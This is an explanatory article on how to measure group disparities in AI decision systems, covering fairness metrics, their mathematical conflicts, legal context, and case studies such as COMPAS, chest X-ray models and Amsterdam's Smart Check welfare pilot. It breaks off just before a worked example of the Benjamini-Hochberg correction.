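# Measuring outcome bias in deployed AI decision systems

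## What is being measured: decisions, outcomes and group differences

Organisations use AI systems to screen job applicants, flag benefit claims, choose tax returns for audit, approve loans and match faces for the police. Measuring outcome bias in such a system means checking whether its decisions or errors differ between groups defined by a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. Each measurement covers one deployment, meaning one organisation's use of a particular model version and threshold for one purpose, on a particular population and under a particular staff procedure. A disparity is a measured difference between groups in decisions or errors.

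### From score to decision

Most of these systems first produce a score for how likely something is, such as a borrower defaulting. They then compare the score with a threshold to reach a yes or no. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) write this as d(x) = 1 if s(x) ≥ t, where x is the information on file about a person, s(x) is the score and t is the threshold. The choice of t is a policy decision. Using the same model, a benefit agency with few investigators may set it high, while one that worries more about overpayment may set it low.

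The system's yes or no is often only a recommendation. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that courts and hospitals give the score to a human expert, who makes the overall decision. The final decisions can therefore show different disparities from the recommendations. If a recruiter overrules the software more often for older applicants, this can create or remove a gap between age groups, and testing the software alone would not detect the change.

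A full measurement needs four inputs, which are the decision taken at a stated point in that chain, each person's group, the true outcome, and a defined population. The true outcome is given by a ground-truth label, which records what was actually the case, such as whether the borrower repaid. The population must be defined because almost every measure below is a share of something, and "everyone who applied" and "everyone who got past the online form" give different shares.

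### The measures and their formulas

Take an invented case. A benefit agency runs 6,000 claims through a system that flags likely overpayments for investigation. Half come from group A and half from group B, and the agency later learns the truth about every claim. A confusion matrix sorts the claims by decision and by truth. Here it is for both groups, one to a row:

| | Flagged, overpaid (true positives, TP) | Flagged, correct (false positives, FP) | Not flagged, overpaid (false negatives, FN) | Not flagged, correct (true negatives, TN) |
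|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 420 | 280 | 180 | 2,120 |
| Group B | 840 | 560 | 360 | 1,240 |

Nearly all the usual group measures come out of these eight numbers.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B | Needs true outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: share who get the favourable decision (here, no flag) | (TN + FN) / all | 76.7% | 53.3% | No |
| Impact ratio | group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate | 1.00 | 0.70 | No |
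| Base rate (p) | (TP + FN) / all | 20% | 40% | Yes |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 70% | 70% | Yes |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 11.7% | 31.1% | Yes |
| Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 60% | 60% | Yes |

The agency could calculate the selection rate and the impact ratio the day after the system ran, because they require only decisions and group membership. This explains much of their popularity. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) describes comparing selection rates as the usual test when no ground truth exists, both in practice and in legal frameworks.

 

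*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) traces the impact ratio to the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio depends on which outcome the agency counts. Group B's ratio is 0.70 if the agency counts unflagged claims, but if it counts flags, group B's rate is twice group A's.

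Neither figure shows whether the flagged claims had anything wrong with them. The agency needs outcomes to determine that, but many organisations learn outcomes only for the people who received one of the two decisions.

Calibration needs the scores as well as the outcomes. A score is calibrated across groups if, at every value s, people with that score have the outcome equally often whichever group they belong to:

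P(Y = 1 | S = s, group A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, group B)

where Y = 1 means that the outcome is true. Precision lumps together everyone above the threshold, whereas calibration concerns each score separately, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) warns against swapping one for the other. A calibrated score can still give unequal precision, as Chouldechova (2017) explains in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, because one group's flagged members may sit just over the threshold while the other's sit far above it. Kleinberg and colleagues use a stricter version, in which 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 must actually have the outcome, in each group. The looser version is weak indeed: Corbett-Davies and Goel note that a score running exactly backwards, high for the safest people and low for the riskiest, would pass it.

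### Why the measures conflict

An auditor who compared only true positive rates or precision in the invented case would find no disparity at all. Yet a claimant in group B whose claim is correct is 2.7 times as likely to face investigation as one in group A. The two findings are compatible, and with these base rates they have to occur together. Chouldechova's paper gives the identity that links them, written here with the true positive rate:

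FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

In a group of N people with base rate p and true positive rate TPR, there are TPR × p × N true positives. Precision (PPV) is the share of flagged claims that are true positives, so the number of false positives is the number of true positives times (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing the false positives by the (1 − p) × N people without the outcome gives a false positive rate of p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR. With a precision of 0.6 and a true positive rate of 0.7, the false positive rate is 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.7, or 11.7%, at a base rate of 20%, and 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.7, or 31.1%, at a base rate of 40%.

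The agency could equalise the false positive rates, but then precision or the true positive rate would differ between the groups. If it held precision at 60%, it would catch only 26% of group B's overpaid claims instead of 70%. If it held the true positive rate at 70%, precision would have to rise to 80% in group B while staying at 60% in group A, so a flagged claim from group B would be more likely to be overpaid than one from group A.

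Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores. They considered three conditions: their strict form of calibration, equal average scores in both groups for people who have the outcome, and equal average scores in both groups for people who do not. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Even satisfying them approximately requires something close to one of those cases. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, including human judgement.

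Both papers address a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that Broward County, Florida, used to help decide which defendants to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* found that 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. The vendor, Northpointe, objected in equivant's *Response to ProPublica* that this comparison ignored the groups' different base rates of reoffending and that the scores were equally accurate for both groups.

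By ProPublica's counts, precision was similar for Black and white defendants, at 63% and 59%, while the base rates of reoffending were 51% and 39%. Those base rates were too high because of a data-processing error, which *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found had inflated the overall two-year rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changes precision but barely affects the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people who did not reoffend.

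Which measure to prefer depends partly on whose position is at stake. A claimant who has done nothing wrong faces a risk of being flagged equal to the false positive rate, while an investigator who opens a flagged file can use precision to judge how likely the flag is to be correct. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases but does not specify how to measure bias, according to *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026). A system can therefore appear unbiased in a report that gives only one measure because of which measure the report's author chose.

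### Disparity and discrimination

Grazioso and colleagues explain that a statistical disparity between groups does not necessarily amount to discrimination under EU law, but it may establish facts from which a court can presume discrimination, and the respondent must then prove equal treatment. Group measures are also little help to a person contesting a single refusal. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) notes that they describe populations and cannot locate or explain an individual decision.

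US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which involves a discriminatory purpose, from disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral may be unlawful because it has an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group. EU law draws a broadly similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) discusses the landmark case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma for promotion, which drastically limited the number of eligible Black employees. The Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and held the requirement illegal, regardless of the company's motive. The same disparity would have been lawful if the diploma had been necessary for the work.

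Claims about AI tools usually fall under disparate impact because the tools make it unclear who made a decision and how, employment lawyers told Bloomberg Government in *Trump’s Disparate Impact Blow Makes AI Bias Claims Even Tougher* (2025). On June 9, 2026, however, the Justice Department issued an opinion that liability for disparate effects alone, without regard to an employer's likely intent, is unconstitutional under Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, as HR Law Watch reports in *disparate impact theory faces further federal scrutiny* (2026). The opinion is not binding and cannot shield employers from liability, Djuric (2026) notes in *US federal*. The EEOC is also close to withdrawing its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. But the law firm Epstein Becker Green lists eight states, including California,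 Illinois and New York, that have kept or expanded disparate-impact liability. These developments may well affect whether employers want an impact ratio on file, but they don't change how to calculate it.

### Whether to adjust for differences between groups

Suppose that group B's claims actually contain more overpayments. A system that treated equally risky claims the same way would normally flag group B more often, and would usually flag more of its correct claims too. Corbett-Davies and Goel base their argument against comparing raw error rates on this point. In the Broward County data, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences, so a single threshold on an accurate risk estimate would be expected to produce unequal false positive rates. Starting from a threshold of 25%, the least harmful way to equalise those rates would be to use 17% for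 one group and 31% for the other. People with the same risk would then be jailed or released depending on their race.

In their thought experiment, prosecutors begin charging many more Black people with minor drug offences, and courts release these low-risk defendants before trial. The Black false positive rate falls because the number of Black defendants who do not reoffend grows. The measure improves even though the policy arguably hurts the group.

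An apparent remedy is to compare similar people by controlling for education, income or criminal record in a regression and measuring the gap that remains. Sometimes that gap is still large. Chouldechova found that, among COMPAS defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, prior offences and charge severity.

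But adjustment can also remove the effect being tested. Jung and colleagues cite the legal scholar Ian Ayres's point about *Griggs* that controlling for diplomas would probably have shrunk the racial gap in hiring and would have concealed the harm done by the diploma rule. Controlling for neighbourhood likewise hides redlining, the refusal of loans to people in minority neighbourhoods. This problem is called included-variable bias. Its opposite, omitted-variable bias, arises when the analysis leaves out a factor that properly bears on the decision. Calibration does not rule out redlining either. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants by postcode alone and so turns away nearly all Black applicants, including creditworthy ones, even though its scores are perfectly calibrated.

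Jung and colleagues' study of 2.2 million police stops in New York shows how much a measured disparity can depend on the choice of controls. The decisions were made by officers rather than software, but the statistical problem is the same. Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians, so the odds of being frisked were about 1.7 times as high for both minorities as for whites. Controlling for every recorded factor lowered the ratio to about 1.2, but those factors included items such as "furtive movements", which correlated with race and predicted weapons poorly. Controlling only for the estimated chance of finding a weapon raised the ratio to about 2, because stopped white pedestrians were more likely to be armed.

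An adjusted gap may be smaller or larger than the raw one, and it means little without the raw figure and a reason for each control. Jung and colleagues' method suits decisions with a clear aim and a well-measured outcome, but they had to estimate everyone's risk from the people officers frisked. They therefore tested how far an unrecorded clue that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon could change the result. Even allowing for such a clue, officers frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than white pedestrians of equal estimated risk.

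## Why a fair result in one setting does not carry over to another

A vendor that sells one screening model to many customers would like to test it once and show the result to all of them. But a disparity depends on a good deal besides the model. The false positive rate for group g, for example, is

FPR(g) = P(S ≥ t | Y = 0, group g)

where S is the score and t the threshold. The vendor controls the rule that turns a person's file into a score. The customer often sets t, and the files come from whoever happens to apply. Two customers can therefore run identical software and get different gaps between groups.

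### What can change while the model stays the same

One cause is the mix of people within a group. Imagine a model that flags benefit claims for investigation when their score reaches 0.5. Irregular income raises the score, so the model flags 30% of correct claims from people with irregular income but only 5% of those from people with steady income. These percentages are the same for younger and older claimants, and at both agencies that use the model. Each agency receives 1,000 correct claims from each age group.

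| | Steady income | Irregular income | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, older | 800 | 200 | 40 + 60 = 100 | 10% |
| Site A, younger | 800 | 200 | 40 + 60 = 100 | 10% |
| Site B, older | 800 | 200 | 40 + 60 = 100 | 10% |
| Site B, younger | 400 | 600 | 20 + 180 = 200 | 20% |

Many younger claimants at site B do seasonal work, so more of their scores lie above 0.5. A younger claimant there who has done nothing wrong is twice as likely to be investigated as an older one. Testing even a million claims at site A would not reveal this, because a larger sample only makes the estimate for site A more precise. The disparity arises even though the model never receives anyone's age, because the scores depend on income patterns that differ between younger and older claimants.

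Base rates affect some measures but not others. Suppose the model flags 70% of overpaid claims and 10% of correct ones, in every group and at every site. At a site where 20% of claims in both age groups are overpaid, it flags 22% of each group's claims, and 64% of those flags are right. At a second site, 40% of younger people's claims are overpaid but still only 20% of older people's. There the model flags 34% of younger people's claims, and 82% of those flags are right. The equal error rates carry over to the second site, but the equal selection rates and precision do not. The impact ratio, based on unflagged claims, drops from 1.00 to 0.85, and precision differs between the groups by nearly 19 points.

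The same fact on file can also mean different things in different places. Several recent addresses might be a sign of an undeclared change of household in one city and of insecure renting in another. If most insecure renters in the second city belong to one ethnic group, the model will give high scores to that group's correct claims. Two offices may also apply different standards for what counts as an overpayment, which changes the recorded outcome.

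Moving the threshold changes the gap too. If site B raises its threshold until the model flags only 1% of correct claims from people with steady income and 10% from people with irregular income, the false positive rates fall to 2.8% for older claimants and 6.4% for younger ones. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 3.6, but the ratio between the two rates rises from 2.0 to 2.3. At site A, both groups have the same mix of steady and irregular income, so no threshold would produce a gap. The threshold also matters a great deal in UK police face search, a real case covered in a later section.

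Finally, staff may act on the scores differently. Suppose that the model wrongly flags 10% of correct claims from both older and younger claimants. Caseworkers at site A review each flag before opening an investigation, and they dismiss half of the wrong flags against older claimants but only a fifth of those against younger ones. They therefore investigate 5% of older claimants with correct claims and 8% of younger ones. An office that investigates every flag would have no disparity, but it would needlessly investigate more people in both groups.

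### Medical models moved to new hospitals

Much of the evidence on how often this happens comes from medicine, where researchers can run one model on data from several hospitals that already include diagnoses. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, trained a model to recognise 26 common skin conditions, plus a catch-all category, from photographs and patient information. They used 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states, and counted a prediction as accurate if the correct condition was among the model's top three guesses. Accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points on other patients of the same service, but by up to 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

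They then looked for the reason and found that the two datasets differed in nearly every respect. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44, compared with 40 for the American patients. Among people of the same age and sex, some conditions were more common in one dataset than in the other. The images also differed, even after allowing for age, sex and diagnosis. For one type of growth in women over 65, the typical American case contained three photographs and the typical Colombian case five. Distribution shift is the general name for such differences between the data a model was tested on and the data it receives in use.

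Schrouff and colleagues ran their other experiment within a single Boston hospital. They took a model trained on patients in general intensive care to predict who would stay longer than three days, and applied it to patients in the cardiac units. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was about 7 points in both places. But patients aged 45 to 64 were among the groups the model served poorly in general intensive care and among those it served well in the cardiac units. An auditor who compared only the size of the gap would have missed this change.

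In a much larger study, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston. The four tasks were to recognise an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or an X-ray with nothing wrong. The four attributes were age, race, sex, and sex combined with race. For each of the 16 pairings of task and attribute, they used six training methods, several of them designed to reduce unfairness, each with 12 settings and three random starts. They measured the gap between groups in the error most likely to harm a patient, which was a missed case for the disease tasks and a sick patient classified as healthy for the "nothing wrong" task.

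On the Boston data, ordinary training produced a 20-point gap in missed enlarged hearts between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Some of the fairness methods closed this gap with little loss of accuracy. Yang and colleagues then ran the models on a combined collection of X-rays from Stanford, Bethesda, Alicante and Hanoi, where the patients were quite different. About 3% of the Boston images showed a collapsed lung, compared with 28% in one of the Bethesda datasets and 0.3% in Alicante. People over 80 made up 15% of the Boston data and less than 1% of the data from Bethesda.

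In all 16 pairings, the models that were more accurate in Boston also tended to be more accurate elsewhere. Fairness carried over far less reliably. In five pairings, the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was negative, so the models that looked fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. For collapsed lungs, with sex and race combined, the correlation was −0.50. In three more pairings, the correlation was positive but below 0.5. In some of these cases, a hospital that chose the model with the smallest gap in Boston would have done worse than one that chose at random. Yang and colleagues set thresholds separately for each dataset, so some of the change may come from the thresholds rather than the patients.

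They also give a way to break down a change in the gap. For the false positive rates of women and men it reads:

gap at new site = gap at old site + change in women's rate − change in men's rate

In this example, the model moved in the opposite direction, from Stanford, where it was trained, to Boston. The task was again "nothing wrong". At Stanford, the model called almost the same share of sick women and sick men healthy, with a gap of −0.1 points. In Boston, the gap was 3.2 points, to women's disadvantage. The rate had risen for both sexes, but by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. The formula gives a gap of 3.0 points from these figures, and the 0.2-point difference is presumably due to rounding.

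The breakdown is arithmetic and does not identify a cause, but a hospital can use it to decide where to look for one. In this case, that is whatever differs about female patients or their X-rays in Boston. The hospital needs true diagnoses for both groups at the new site to use the breakdown.

Unfair results can also recur across settings. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* examined one large model that can recognise many diseases in chest X-rays. Across five public datasets from different countries, the model consistently underdiagnosed some groups, including female, younger and Black patients, and the gaps between groups were larger than those in board-certified radiologists' diagnoses. Finding a disparity in five places is good reason to expect it in a sixth, but finding none at one site is much weaker evidence that the next will have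 none, since any of the changes described above could create one.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

A disparity appeared to reverse within Amsterdam's welfare office. Caseworkers screened welfare applications by hand and passed suspicious ones to investigators. In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over this screening. It wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of justified ones, and no bias against vulnerable groups. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model used 15 features, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcode. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank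 records or visit the applicant's home.

The city judged fairness by what Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* calls the false positive share. This is the number of wrongly flagged applicants divided by everyone in the group, whereas the false positive rate divides by only those with nothing to investigate. The two are related by

false positive share = FPR × (1 − p)

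where p is the group's base rate, so the city's chosen measure moves whenever base rates do. Lighthouse Reports gives figures for the first version of the model. The false positive shares were 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for Dutch ones, and the false positive rates were 43.9% and 25.9%. Together these imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data, and 47% of the Dutch ones, really did warrant investigation. Caseworkers had been flagging only about 7% of the beneficiary population. If 7% of applications in each group warranted investigation and the error rates stayed the same, the false positive shares would be 41% and 24%. The gap would grow from 4 points to 17 without any change to the model.

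In May 2022 the city tested the first version of the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than people with it, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city checked its caseworkers in the same way, which organisations rarely do, and found nearly the opposite pattern, with caseworkers more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

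To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Among past cases that had warranted investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among cases that had not, it did the reverse. This weakened the link the model could learn between needing investigation and features associated with nationality. Most of the gap by nationality disappeared. The city did not try to correct the gap between men and women, which remained, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model could still discriminate against women with a migration background even if it treated migrants fairly overall.

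Based on these results, the city ran a live pilot, from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, or between April and July according to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. This time it was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than the caseworkers at finding applications that warranted one. Rutger Groot Wassink, the responsible city official, ended the pilot in late November 2023. The register entry, last changed in September 2025 and marked "out of use", still states that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics.

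Moving the model into live use caused only part of the reversal. The first version was biased against non-Dutch applicants, but reweighting had largely removed that bias before the pilot began. In the pilot, the model was biased against Dutch applicants, where the earlier test had found rough equality. The change in the gap between men and women is more striking, because the reweighted model had still disadvantaged men on the earlier applications.

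The pilot's 22% difference could be due to chance. Neither Lighthouse Reports' article nor the Pulitzer Center's gives the pilot's counts for each group, although Lighthouse Reports has put the full confusion matrices in a public code repository. The total allows a rough calculation. Assuming the applicants were 800 women and 800 men, a 22% difference would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the model wrongly flagged about 18% or more of the men. If it wrongly flagged 10% of them, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. If it wrongly flagged 30%, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The first version's false positive shares, 14% and 18%, fall in the range where it is unclear whether chance explains the difference.

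Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot had reversed the direction of bias for most groups. This is some evidence that the reversals were not due to chance, but the groups overlap, so the reversals are not independent. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating, and wanted perhaps 12 more months of testing. His reading was reasonable, because the pilot was too small to establish a reversal with much confidence and gave no support to the claim that the reweighted model was fair.

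If the reversal was real, its cause is uncertain. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low for live applications, because more than half of the training cases had warranted investigation. Raising it would have reduced wrong flags but might not have fixed the disparities. The applicants may well have changed, since the earlier test covered a year of pandemic restrictions and the pilot covered a few months of 2023. Staff judgement is another possible cause, because city staff decided which flagged applications had warranted investigation, and the city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. The pilot's disparities ran in the same direction as the caseworkers' own, which could be a coincidence or a sign of a common source.

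The flag was also only the first of several decisions. According to the Algorithm Register, an enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a colleague then investigated it, and a third employee made the final decision on the benefit. Staff could also send on applications that the model had not flagged, and the city trained them not to rely too heavily on the model. People could narrow or widen a gap in the flags at each step, and the caseworkers' record suggests that their corrections would not have been neutral between groups. To find out, the city would have had to count flags, investigations and refusals separately for each group. It also could not compare the pilot with its old procedure, because the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' initial screening.

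Amsterdam's earlier test used the same model on the same kind of application in the same city, so it was a closer match than almost any test a vendor could offer a new customer. A later section covers repeating a test as conditions change at one site.

### When a test done elsewhere is good evidence

Some results do transfer. In half of Yang and colleagues' 16 pairings, the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere had a correlation of 0.5 or more, and for fluid around the lungs with age as the attribute, the correlation was 0.98. A correlation that high means the models kept almost the same order, from smallest gap to largest, but it would be just as high if every gap had doubled outside Boston.

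Yang and colleagues also found a better way to choose a model when data from the new site are unavailable. They measured how easily a second model could predict a patient's age, race or sex from the disease model's internal representation of the X-ray. Across 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute, choosing the disease model that held the least of this information led, on average, to smaller gaps at outside sites than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. This can help a hospital decide which model to try, but it does not estimate how large the gap will be at that hospital.

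Schrouff and colleagues set out conditions, drawn from earlier work, under which a gap must stay the same:

- The gap in selection rates is unchanged if, within each group, people's inputs have the same distribution at both sites.
- The gaps in true and false positive rates are unchanged if the inputs have the same distribution at both sites among people of the same group and the same true outcome.

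The condition for error rates fails in the example of younger and older claimants, because irregular incomes are more common among younger people with correct claims at site B than at site A. Both conditions also assume that the threshold stays the same, and they apply to the model's decisions, not to what staff do afterwards.

An organisation can check the condition for selection rates without knowing any outcomes, but if it has the inputs, it can run the model on them and calculate its own selection rates instead of relying on someone else's. Relying on error rates measured elsewhere would save money, because true outcomes are expensive to collect, but checking the condition for error rates requires true outcomes for some of the organisation's own cases. Schrouff and colleagues designed a statistical test for this that needs only a small dataset from the new site. When they compared random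 halves of the same data, the test raised a false alarm about 5% of the time, as intended, and it detected a difference that they had created deliberately. Its false-alarm rate varied more when samples were small. Failing to find a difference in a few hundred cases is therefore weak evidence that two populations match.

A more selective approach is to identify which people at the new site the earlier test covers. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) do this with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record and then tries to rebuild it. They train it on the data used to develop the original model. It rebuilds a record less accurately when the record differs from that data, so the error indicates how unusual a new patient is. A vendor could give customers the trained autoencoder without sharing any patient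 records.

The study applied the method to Dutch heart patients, using models that predict death after catheter-based heart valve replacement. In several settings, a model performed poorly overall at the new site but as well as it had originally for some subgroups of patients. In others, overall performance was acceptable but performance for particular subgroups was poor. The study measured accuracy, not gaps between protected groups, but an organisation could split people the same way in a bias test. If most of its older applicants resemble those in the vendor's data and most of its younger ones do not, it would do well to spend more of its budget on checking outcomes for younger applicants. Similar inputs do not guarantee similar results, though, because the same input may go with a different outcome at the new site.

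A fairness test done elsewhere deserves some weight if it used the same model version, threshold and staff procedure as the new site, and if the vendor can show results from several sites, including some that resemble the new one. The spread between sites matters more than the average, and pooled results, which are common in hiring, don't show it. If the gap in false positive rates was between 1 and 2 points at each of ten varied employers, an eleventh has reason to expect a similar gap, and could use a modest local sample with true outcomes to check whether its own is far outside that range. If the gap ran from −5 to 8 points across the ten, the eleventh employer could infer almost nothing from the average and would need a full test of its own.

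## Which decisions to count together

An average can hide differences between ten employers or within one. Anyone who calculates a selection rate has to make two choices, either of which can hide a disparity or create one. The first is the unit, such as all of a vendor's customers, one employer, one job, one office or one month. The second is the pool, meaning the people within that unit who make up the denominator, which could be everyone who applied, everyone the system scored, or everyone who was eligible.

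### Pooling jobs, offices and months

Suppose an employer uses one screening tool for two jobs, and 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for each job.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 600 (60%) | 400 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 400 (40%) | 600 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Both jobs | 1,000 (50%) | 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 |

The pooled ratio is perfect because each group's disadvantage in one job offsets its advantage in the other. But a member of group B who wanted job 1 is still at a disadvantage. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example in which a system recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, and the overall rates still match.

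Pooling can also produce a disparity that exists in neither job. An employer might select 60% of applicants from each group for job 1 and 20% from each group for job 2. If 800 members of group A apply for job 1 and 200 for job 2, the employer selects 520 of them, or 52%. If 200 members of group B apply for job 1 and 800 for job 2, the employer selects 280 of them, or 28%. The ratio of group B's selection rate to group A's is then 0.54 when the jobs are pooled, although it is 1.00 in each job.

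Both results follow from the same formula. The pooled selection rate of group g is

s(g) = Σⱼ w(g, j) × s(g, j)

where s(g, j) is the group's selection rate in job j and w(g, j) is the share of its applications that went to job j. The pooled rates of two groups can differ because the jobs treat them differently or because the groups applied for different jobs. They can also agree because these two effects cancel. The same arithmetic applies to offices with different thresholds, and to the months before and after a change of model.

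The best unit is therefore usually the smallest one in which the same model, threshold and staff procedure applied to everyone. A pooled figure is still useful when the employer or its software decides which job each person is considered for. If the software steers group B towards the job with the 20% selection rate, the steering is itself a decision to test, and separate figures for each job would not show it.

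### Who belongs in the pool

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 younger and 1,000 older people apply for a job that requires an online assessment. 900 of the younger people and 600 of the older people finish it, and the system recommends half of each group. Among the people it scored, the impact ratio is 1.00. Among all applicants, it recommends 45% of the younger group and 30% of the older group, so the ratio is 0.67. A vendor whose records begin with the completed assessment could calculate only the first ratio.

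Restricting the pool to eligible people can also hide a disparity, just as controlling for diplomas would have in *Griggs*. But the restriction is sometimes sensible. An employer hiring surgeons, for example, learns little from counting rejected applicants who lack medical degrees.

Even the full set of applicants may be the wrong pool, because an employer influences who applies. Under the federal guideline on selection rates in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a small difference may count as adverse impact, the legal term for a substantially lower selection rate, if the employer's actions discouraged one group disproportionately. A large difference may not count if special recruiting brought in minority or female candidates who were unlike the usual applicants.

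### The four-fifths rule and its test

The same guideline contains the four-fifths rule, under which an impact ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact. The rule concerns only the size of the difference, so analysts usually combine it with a test of whether chance could explain the difference. Bommasani and colleagues use a two-sample z-test:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

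p̂ = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

Here s₁ is the selection rate of the group selected at the highest rate, s₂ is the rate of the group being compared with it, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each. The selection rate of the two groups combined is p̂. The denominator of z is the typical size of the gap that chance would produce if both groups had an underlying rate of p̂. When two groups have the same underlying rate, chance produces a gap at least 1.96 times that size, in either direction, about 5% of the time. Bommasani and colleagues count a position as showing adverse impact only if the impact ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96.

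The invented cases below show how the two requirements behave as the numbers grow.

| Applicants in each group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | z | Meets both requirements? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% and 30% | 0.60 | 0.9 | No |
| 100 | 50% and 38% | 0.76 | 1.7 | No |
| 1,000 | 50% and 38% | 0.76 | 5.4 | Yes |
| 100,000 | 50% and 49.5% | 0.99 | 2.2 | No |
| 100,000 | 50% and 42% | 0.84 | 35.9 | No |

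With few applicants, the ratio alone is nearly useless. If two groups of ten people each have a true selection rate of 50%, one group's observed rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about 56% of the time. With 100 people in each group, this still happens about 11% of the time. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) reports simulations in which the rule also often indicated adverse impact where the groups did not differ.

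Adding the z-test removes most of these false alarms, but it makes real disparities harder to find in jobs with few applicants. If a job has 50 applicants from each group and true selection rates of 60% and 40%, the combined test would miss the disparity nearly half the time. A negative result for such a job is therefore weak evidence of equal treatment. The next section explains how many cases a test needs.

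With very many applicants, even trivial gaps can be significant on the z-test, such as the half-point difference in the fourth row. The four-fifths rule excludes those gaps, but it also excludes the one in the last row, where the employer selected 8,000 fewer people from one group than from the other. Under the guideline, a smaller difference may still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, so an auditor who treats 0.8 as a pass mark is leaving out part of the rule.

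The ratio also makes disparities look small when nearly everyone is selected. Selection rates of 99% and 80% give a ratio of 0.81, even though the employer rejects one group 20 times as often as the other.

### Testing many jobs at once

Splitting an employer's data by job stops opposite disparities in different jobs from cancelling out, but it multiplies the number of tests. If 772 jobs had no real disparity, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 39 of them.

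The Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the share of false alarms among the jobs flagged. It starts from each test's p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups' true rates were equal. The analyst then:

1. ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest;
2. compares the p-value at rank k with (k/m) × 0.05;
3. finds the highest rank at which the p-value is no larger than this limit, and flags that job and every job ranked before it.

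Here is the procedure for five jobs:

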